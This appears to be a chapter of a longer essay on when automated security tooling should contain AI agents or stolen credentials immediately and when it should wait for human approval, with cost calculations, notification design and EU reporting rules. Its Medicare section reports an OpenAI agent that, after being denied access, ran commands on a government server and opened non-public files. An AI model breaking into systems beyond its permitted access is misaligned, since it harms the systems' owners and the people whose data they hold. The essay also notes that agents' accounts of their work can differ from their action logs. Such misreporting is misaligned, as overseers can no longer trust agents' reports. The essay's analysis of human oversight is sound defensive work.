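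In *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, Hammar and Stadler (2021) extend this to several defensive steps in a fixed order. In their experiments, the defender first revokes users' certificates, then blocks suspicious addresses, and finally blocks the gateway, which cuts off every customer. They prove that, if heavier alert traffic is a consistent enough sign of an intrusion, there is an optimal policy whose threshold never falls from one step to the next. Revoking certificates can therefore require less certainty than blocking the gateway.

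Suppose that disabling one credential costs $20,000 if the alert is false and cuts losses from a real attack from $10,000 a minute to $1,000. Isolating the database stops the attack completely but costs $2 million if the alert is false. An engineer responds after 30 minutes but misses 20% of attacks, and a missed attack costs $600,000 even if the credential has been disabled. Disabling the credential at once is worthwhile if the probability that the alert is real is above about 9%. Isolating the database without asking the engineer is worthwhile only above 93%, or above 85% if the credential has not been disabled first. Between 9% and 93%, the program should disable the credential and let the engineer decide whether to isolate the database.

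Unlike this arrangement, Hammar and Stadler's defender never consults a person. It waits for more evidence in steps of 30 seconds. The simple formula omits this option, which can be valuable when containment is expensive. Suppose an alert about the database has a 60% probability of being a real attack, and a second signal will be available a minute later. That signal catches 80% of attacks and fires falsely once in 500 harmless cases. Waiting costs $10,000 if the attack is real. If the second signal fires, the probability of an attack rises to 99.8%. If it does not, the probability falls to 23%.

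However, better thresholds cannot make up for poor evidence. In Hammar and Stadler's test network, intrusions by the two more skilled attackers mostly produced alerts like those on an ordinary day. All three attackers in the test followed fixed scripts.

### Containing for a limited time

A time limit on containment helps only if it is longer than the reviewer's delay. Suppose the $20,000 cost of a wrongful containment consists of $5,000 for restarting jobs and $500 for each of the 30 minutes until an engineer restores the service. A ten-minute limit would halve that cost to $10,000. But a thief with a copied key could resume at minute 11, and the loss would reach $200,000 by the time the engineer answered at minute 30. Including misses, the expected loss from a real attack is $280,000. Asking first has a lower expected cost than the ten-minute limit when *p* is below 11%, and containing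 until the engineer answers has a lower expected cost when *p* is above 4%, so the ten-minute limit is never the best of the three.

A one-hour limit is more useful. The engineer normally answers within the hour, so the limit has no effect on most nights. If nobody answers, it caps the cost of a false alarm at $35,000, compared with $155,000 for a five-hour outage. It still works poorly against a stolen key, since the thief could return after an hour.

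### Acting after a veto window

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) describes plans for passing a decision between people and software agents. One plan, written H(5)A, gives a human up to five units of time to decide, and then the agent decides. A veto window works the same way. The paper's agents can also change the conditions of a decision, such as its deadline. A narrow containment similarly gives the engineer more time to answer.

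At night, when the engineer takes 30 minutes, a five-minute window only delays containment. It adds $50,000 to the loss from a real attack and prevents no mistakes. It can help when the response time varies. Suppose an engineer answers after 3 minutes in 60% of cases and after 30 in the rest, again missing 20% of attacks. The window closes at minute 6:

| Arrangement | Expected loss if the attack is real | Expected cost if the alert is false | Best when *p* is |
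|---|---|---|---|
| Contain at once | $10,000 | $20,000 | Above 11% |
| Five-minute veto window | $110,400 | $8,000 | Between 6% and 11% |
| Ask first | $230,400 | $0 | Below 6% |

The window is best only in a narrow range, partly because a reviewer who answers quickly can still veto the containment of a real attack.

### The same reasoning for proposed changes

When an AI agent proposes a change, usually no attack is under way, and the company has to decide how many actions to review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) writes the expected cost per action as

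*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*),

where *a* is the share of actions that run without review, *c* the cost of a review, *h* the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and *β* a measure of how errors spread through later unreviewed actions. If *h* is at least as large as *c*, the cheapest choice is to review everything, which supports approval for high-risk changes. The book presents this as a conceptual model without estimated values.

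The model assumes that a review prevents all the harm. If reviewers miss 86% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, and errors do not spread, a review is worthwhile only when the expected harm is more than about seven times the cost of the review. Showing reviewers better evidence would lower that threshold.

*When Should Users Check?* (Weitekamp and MacLellan, 2025) places confirmations to minimize the user's time. In its study of 48 participants, confirming at intermediate steps shortened tasks by 13.54% compared with confirming only at the end. Minimizing the user's time is a suitable goal for errors that people can fix by redoing the work, but not for the deletion of a production database.

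### What the calculation leaves out

A company rarely knows *p*, *C* or *D* well. If the true *C* is twice the estimate and the true *D* is half of it, the 5% threshold becomes 19%. If the errors are reversed, it becomes 1%. Lee and colleagues warn that quantifying every factor is usually misleading, and they recommend comparing relative sizes instead. This comparison is enough for many decisions. For example, a trigger that is right 78% of the time is above every threshold from 1% to 19%. An alert with a probability of 6% falls within that range, so the decision depends on how accurate the estimates are.

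The probability and the loss may also be related, a complication that *The threshold model revisited* considers for medicine. For example, a careful intruder may set off fewer alerts and steal more, in which case the program would assign a low probability to the attacks where waiting does the most harm.

Attackers also adapt to the rule. In *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023), the attacker's best response also has thresholds, which depend on how likely the defender is to act. An intruder who knows that engineers answer in 3 minutes by day and 30 at night will attack at night. Averaging the two values of *D* gives a threshold of about 8%, which is too high for night attacks, so the company should use 13% by day and 5% at night.

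*Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) handles such timing by seeking the lowest-cost thresholds that limit the damage from any attack, whenever it starts. Neither approach covers an attacker who wants to trigger containment, as in Enriquez's test, where the alert is real but containment still achieves the attacker's goal.

Customers and others outside the company bear some of the losses. If a theft costs customers as much as it costs the company, counting their losses doubles the damage figure and lowers the threshold from 5% to 3%. If a wrongful containment also costs customers as much as it costs the company, counting those losses too returns the threshold to 5%. A company that counts customers' losses from theft but not from outages will contain too readily, and one that counts their losses from outages but not from theft will wait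 too long.

The option with the lower average loss can still carry a small chance of a very large one. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which models when an AI assistant should stay silent, ask or act, therefore adds a cap on the probability of a severe loss. In the first invented case, asking has the lower average loss at *p* = 4%, but it leaves a 0.8% chance that the reviewer dismisses a real attack and the company loses the full $600,000. A company that tolerates only a 0.5% chance of such a loss should contain instead. A cap can also rule out containment. If the company stops the database at *p* = 90%, there is a 10% chance that it causes a $2 million outage when there is no attack.

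Finally, a person may recognize types of attack that a program wasn't built to detect. In Canale's simulation, tuned detection rules caught 85% of attacks of the types known when the rules were written, but only 22% of attacks of types added later. If half of a trigger's alerts were real when the attacks were of known types, only about a fifth would be real when equally frequent attacks were of new types, assuming the same number of false alarms. The reviewer may also find a better response than the proposed one, such as moving essential services to another role before revoking the compromised role. The formula leaves out this benefit because its reviewer can only accept or reject.

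*SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for AI agents that help security teams, leaves more to people. It sends a decision to a person when the program is too uncertain, and blocks irreversible actions until somebody approves them. A program choosing between two responses is most uncertain when it rates them equally, which may well happen when an alert has a 50% chance of being real. In the first invented case, that is ten times the probability at which containing at once becomes better. Waiting for an engineer before acting would be harmful if the attack were real. If the situation is unfamiliar but the credential is easy to replace, the program should disable the credential first and then let the engineer investigate.

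## Notifying people after the fact

People notified after the fact can no longer prevent the act, however fast and detailed the message is. An engineer who learns at 03:06 that a program disabled `patch-agent` at 03:05 has not consented to it, because it was too late to refuse. This is the basic objection to notification after the fact.

Automatic containment is legitimate only if consent for it comes from pre-authorization. Notice after the fact lets somebody correct a mistake and lets the people affected ask who decided on the response and why.

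### Five conditions

A company is justified in containing first and telling people afterwards if it meets five conditions:

1. The responsible people authorized this response to this event in advance.
2. Waiting for an answer would defeat the purpose of the response.
3. The response is narrow.
4. Staff can undo it.
5. Somebody who can undo it hears about it promptly.

The company authorized the containment of `patch-agent`, but revoking the sessions of `patch-prod` also interrupts the nightly backup. If the backup team never agreed to that, the authorization is incomplete. A general instruction to "take any action needed to protect the account" is too vague for the people who signed it to have known what they were accepting. The authorization should name the trigger, the steps and the longest interruption that each team accepts. An authorization can go out of date, because a role that one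 service used in January may serve forty by October.

An exposed key that is in use from an unknown address is more urgent than one that has gone unused for a year and turns up on an internal page only employees can read. An engineer could leave the second until morning at little risk. Containment is meant to make the copied key useless, and every minute of waiting leaves the first one usable.

Blocking outgoing traffic from the agent's server meets the narrowness condition because the server runs nothing else. If the server also handled customer logins, the same step would be too broad. Narrow steps also make the authorization more meaningful, because people can foresee their consequences.

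**Reversal.** Staff can restore an identity's permissions in minutes, but they can't recover the sales the company lost in the meantime. The earlier recovery formula, *n* + *r* ≤ *W*, applies here too, with *W* now the time before the interruption does lasting harm. That might be a day for the backup and ten minutes for a payment service. If noticing the problem and restoring the payment service takes longer than ten minutes, the containment is not usefully reversible, even though staff can reverse every setting.

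A prompt notice shortens *n* only if it reaches someone with the permissions and knowledge to act. An engineer who cannot lift the denial on `patch-agent` can only pass the message on. In Enriquez's test, the program had also disabled the domain administrator's account, so staff would have needed another way in even if they had been notified immediately.

Meeting four of the conditions does not make up for failing the fifth. Suppose a program detects what looks like a theft of customer files from a storage bucket at 03:05 and permanently deletes the files that are still there. The bucket's owners had authorized this, waiting would have exposed more files if the theft were real, the deletion affects one bucket, and an engineer with full rights over it gets the notice within a minute. By 03:15 she has found that a new backup program nobody had registered was downloading the files, but she can't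 restore the ones that were deleted.

The deletion should have waited for approval. Better still, the program could have blocked all reading of the bucket. That would have stopped a thief just as well, and the engineer could have reversed it at 03:15. If the company wants deletion to be automatic, it needs to keep a copy somewhere the intruder can't reach, so that staff can undo the deletion.

### A military rule for fast attacks

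The US Department of Defense has had a rule of similar form since 2012. The January 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action normally needs review by senior officials before development and again before the military fields it.

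The directive exempts some defensive systems from this review. The exemption covers local defence of places such as crewed ships and bases against attacks that are time-critical or too numerous to handle one by one. An operator must supervise the system, and it may target objects but not people. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles is the usual example.

The argument for automatic containment is similar. People decide beforehand when to switch the system on, the attack leaves no time to consider each shot, and the permitted response is limited. So even a military that insists on human judgement lets people approve a category of responses in advance when individual approval would come too late.

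The comparison does not extend to reversal, because nobody can undo an interception. The directive relies instead on supervision by an operator, who must be able to stop the engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. There may be no one watching when a program contains an identity at 03:05, so containment has to be reversible. The targets also differ, since a suspicious identity, unlike an incoming missile, may well be the company's own agent doing its job.

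The exemption also removes only the senior review, so the directive's requirements for testing, training and compliance with the law of war still apply. The directive does not accept a report after firing as a replacement for the operator. It therefore supports pre-authorizing urgent, narrow responses, but not treating telling people afterwards as enough.

### A model notice

A notice about `patch-agent`, on a Tuesday morning, could read as follows:

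| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Subject | Containment program cut off `patch-agent` at 03:05. Updates have stopped and the backup needs a restart. |
| What the log shows | From 03:01, calls signed with the agent's key came from an address outside our networks. The agent's own server was using the key at the same time. The outside caller took on the role `patch-prod` once. |
| What we don't know | Whether someone stole the key, and whether the outside caller read any data. |
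| What the program did | 03:05: paused the agent, denied `patch-agent` every action, revoked `patch-prod` sessions. 03:06: disabled the key and cut off the agent's server, except for investigators' tools. 03:09: AWS was refusing calls from `patch-agent`, so the program revoked `patch-prod` sessions again. |
| What stopped working | Security updates, with six of ten servers finished. The nightly backup, which stopped at 03:05. No customer service has reported a fault. |
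| How to undo it | Backup only: clear the job's stored credentials and restart it. This does not require lifting the containment. False alarm: restore the saved settings from the incident record, then issue a new key. Possible theft: keep the denial until at least 16:00 on Wednesday. |
| Who decides next | The on-call engineer acknowledges by 03:20 and decides about the backup by 04:00. The owner of the update service decides by 10:00 whether to restore or rebuild it. |
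| If nobody answers | At 03:20 the system phones the second engineer. At 10:00 it phones the head of operations. The containment stays in place. |

The notice describes two addresses using one key without stating whether there was an attack, because an engineer who reads "intruder detected" may look only for evidence that confirms it. The Wednesday deadline allows slightly more than 36 hours because temporary credentials can last up to 36 hours.

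Software can fill in most of the fields from the cloud provider's log and the containment program's record, which is safer than asking a model for a summary. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking agents' accounts of their work against the raw action logs, because the two can differ.

Microsoft's Defender shows much of this information in its security console. According to Microsoft, when attack disruption acts, the incident gets a tag and a yellow banner, and a diagram shows the contained accounts or devices. Staff can also set up email notifications. The banner helps an analyst who already has the incident open, but the owner of a stopped service may never look at the console and would need a separate message.

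### Four groups of recipients

The on-call engineer needs the full notice immediately, by phone or pager, because the engineer can limit the damage of a mistake. The account that receives the notice must not depend on the identity the program has just disabled.

Service owners need to know what has stopped and what they have to decide. At 03:06 the backup's owner needs to be told, because they may know that tonight's copy is the last one before a risky database change. The update service's owner can probably wait until morning. The company should record beforehand which owners it may wake, because an engineer who has to look them up during an incident will miss some.

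Affected customers need a notice only if a service they use has stopped or someone may have reached their data. Neither is true of the `patch-agent` case at 03:06, so no notice is needed at that point. For an outage, a short public message within minutes is enough. It should give the fault, any workaround and the time of the next update, but not how the company detected the intruder, who may also read it. If the intruder opened customers' data, those customers need to know what the data contained and what they can do, such as changing a password.

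Regulators need an account of what happened that they can check, and the law sets the deadlines for providing it. One person should be responsible for meeting those deadlines from the start of the incident, because the engineers will be busy with the repair.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Nobody contained the agent, but the case shows how a notice can fail. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in September, as reported in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

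The agent was working in an internal training and evaluation environment. ABC Color's *OpenAI dice que su respuesta ante la infiltración en la sanidad australiana* (2026) describes the agent's task as researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. When the portal denied it access to some information, the agent found a way to run commands on the server and opened non-public files.

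Most of this timeline comes from government emails and text messages that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarizes:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing past runs |
| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
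| 11 September, 14:12 | The agency's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw that the agent had used |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the breach |

OpenAI emailed Services Australia twelve weeks after its agent breached the Medicare web portal. OpenAI did not know about the breach for roughly the first eight weeks, but it did for the last four, when Services Australia could have been fixing the flaw. According to the email, the flaw let someone send commands to the server without an account or password, so anyone else who found it could have done the same. The consequences appear to have been small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to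 patient records.

The choice of recipient caused further delay. OpenAI emailed an address for security tips from the public, which staff check only once a day, according to The Standard's *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. The email went unread for almost 36 hours. *OpenAI admits Australian govt website breach response 'not good enough'* (Dar, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing that colleagues had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. That was reasonable, because technical staff had to repair the flaw. But nobody seems to have made sure that those staff had read the email, and a phone call on 10 September could have saved a day and a half.

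Services Australia did no better. Its systems did not detect the breach in June, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government would investigate why. The agency found the email on a Friday afternoon but did not start testing whether the flaw was real until the Monday.

Kwon drew the lesson that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. OpenAI now says it will notify affected organizations before it fully understands an incident. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that OpenAI told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

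Early notices will contain more mistakes, so the sender has to mark what it has not yet checked and correct any errors later. Even OpenAI's late notice may have needed a correction. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but ABC Color lists credentials among the things the model consulted. If the model did read any, Services Australia needed to replace them, but the email gave the agency no reason to do so.

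### Human oversight in EU law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) requires that people can oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. This includes being able to override or reverse a system's output, and to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure.

Most agents that maintain cloud systems are probably not high-risk. The high-risk category includes AI that serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure, and the Act's recitals give fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres as an example. Under the same recital, components meant solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components. Article 14 would therefore not cover `patch-agent` at an ordinary retailer, and it probably would not cover the program that contains the agent either.

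Where Article 14 does apply, it generally does not require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Automatic containment is compatible with the article as long as people can also stop the system and reverse what it did. The "safe state" is harder to guarantee, because an agent cut off halfway through changing fire-alarm settings may leave the alarm off. Containment would also have to restore a configuration that staff know to be safe.

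The obligation has not started yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed it from 2 August 2026. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for safety components covered by EU product-safety laws.

### Deadlines for reporting

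Two EU laws with reporting deadlines already apply. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data. NIS2 is a cybersecurity directive that each member state puts into national law. It mainly covers medium-sized and large organizations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing.

| Law | Event | Recipient | Deadline after the organization becomes aware |
|---|---|---|---|
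| GDPR, Article 33 | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Data protection authority | 72 hours where feasible |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Personal data breach with a likely high risk to people | The people concerned | Without undue delay |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Significant incident | National response team or authority | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notification within 72 |

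NIS2 also requires a final report within a month of the fuller notification. Where appropriate, organizations must tell customers without undue delay if a significant incident is likely to harm the service they receive.

Suppose an engineer confirms at 04:00 on Tuesday that someone stole `patch-agent`'s key and used it to open a server holding customer records. The GDPR report is due by 04:00 on Friday, unless the breach is unlikely to put those customers at risk. The company can send details later, in stages, so an unfinished investigation doesn't justify waiting. If NIS2 covers the company and the incident is significant, the early warning is due by 04:00 on Wednesday.

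If containment stopped the thief before any access to personal data, there is nothing to report under the GDPR. NIS2 may still apply, because an incident can be significant if it was capable of causing severe disruption, and the theft of a key that can change production servers might meet that test. Even when the alarm is false, the containment itself may cause a reportable incident. EU rules for cloud providers treat a complete outage of more than 30 minutes as significant. European data protection authorities also regard a temporary loss of access to personal data as a possible breach, which could matter if a program cuts off a hospital's patient records.

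The GDPR deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of a breach, which the authorities' guidance describes as being reasonably certain that one has happened. The program's alert at 03:05 may not meet that standard. But a company that left the alert unread until Thursday could hardly argue that it had investigated promptly, so counting from 03:05 is safer. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and applying it only to high-risk breaches. Companies should check whether that change has taken effect when they write their procedures.

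These duties fall on the organization whose data or service an incident affects, so they don't require a company whose agent broke into someone else's system to warn the victim. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they decide whether to give such warnings and would welcome a law (Jose, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). In November 2026 the Australian government said it would require AI companies to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, with legislation to follow in 2027.

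Breach reports can be slow even when the law sets a deadline. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of the 165 data breaches that Services Australia reported to the privacy regulator over seven years. The agency reported 117 of them at least 50 days after it learned of them.

### When nobody reads the notice

Critics can point to the Medicare email, and to Hugging Face's unanswered alerts in July, as evidence that notices often go unread. More notices could make this worse. The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it with AI-generated suspicious activity* reports that the regulator, Austrac, is worried about receiving too many low-quality, computer-generated reports. Its deputy chief executive, Katie Miller, warned that banks might be sending large volumes just to avoid penalties. A containment program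 could produce the same result, since a company that is only required to send notices can comply even if nobody learns anything from them.

The company should therefore count a person as notified only once they have acknowledged the notice. One click should not count as acknowledgement, for the same reason that it is weak evidence of careful approval. The engineer should have to choose whether to keep, narrow or lift the containment, and give a reason. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people record their own judgement before they see a system's recommendation. Here, the engineer could read the log entries and say whether they look like theft before seeing the program's confidence. This might take two minutes at 03:10, which is acceptable because the thief has already lost access.

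If engineers acknowledge notices faster every month and never lift a containment, they may have stopped reading the notices, or the trigger may have become very accurate. Mitchell and colleagues recommend audits in which reviewers re-examine past decisions. Such audits can show which explanation is correct. The program should send one notice per incident to keep the number down. For example, containing the 11 users and roles in the Sysdig case should produce one notice with 11 entries.

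Each containment decision also needs an expiry date, by which somebody must renew the containment or end it. If nobody decides, the denial stays and the question goes to a more senior person, because lifting it automatically would be dangerous with a stolen key, as described earlier. AWS's quarantines lack such a step, which may be one reason some had lasted about three years.

### When emergency powers spread

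The other worry is that a power granted to deal with stolen credentials will spread to ordinary cases. A security team that has stopped two thieves this way may add a rule for large downloads, then one for breaches of company policy, and eventually one for agents that overspend. Each addition looks small, and the team that adds it doesn't have to deal with the interruptions it causes.

New incident response plans in Microsoft's Azure agent now run in Autonomous mode by default, which shows how easily acting first can become normal. Some of the repairs may be safe enough, but the default applies to all of them, including those that could wait without harm. Microsoft is also extending its attack disruption program, with previews that cover identities at AWS and at Okta, a company that manages logins. The extension may be sensible, but a customer who authorized the program to disable accounts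 on its office network has not thereby authorized it to disable production roles at AWS.

Expiry can limit this spread too. The authorization for each trigger could lapse after six months unless the affected teams renew it. After a lapse, the program would only send alerts for that trigger, so a lapse over a holiday could slow the company's response. A reminder a month ahead should prevent most lapses, and the company can call an engineer for every alert until the teams decide.

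Renewal should depend on a periodic review of every containment, including those nobody complained about. For each one, the reviewers should establish whether the alert was real, whether a person could have answered in time, what stopped working and how long it took to undo the containment. Suppose a new rule for large downloads caused 15 containments in one quarter, only one of them warranted, and engineers typically acknowledged each within three minutes. The rule's precision would be about 7%, below the 13% threshold calculated earlier for a reviewer who answers in three minutes and misses 20% of attacks. With the costs assumed in that calculation, the rule should go back to requiring approval before containment.

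The security team should not conduct this review alone. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who oversee a system should not also benefit from approving its output. A security team benefits whenever a containment looks justified. The owner of the backup job, who lost a night's backup when the program cut off `patch-agent`, would be a better judge of whether the containment was worth it.
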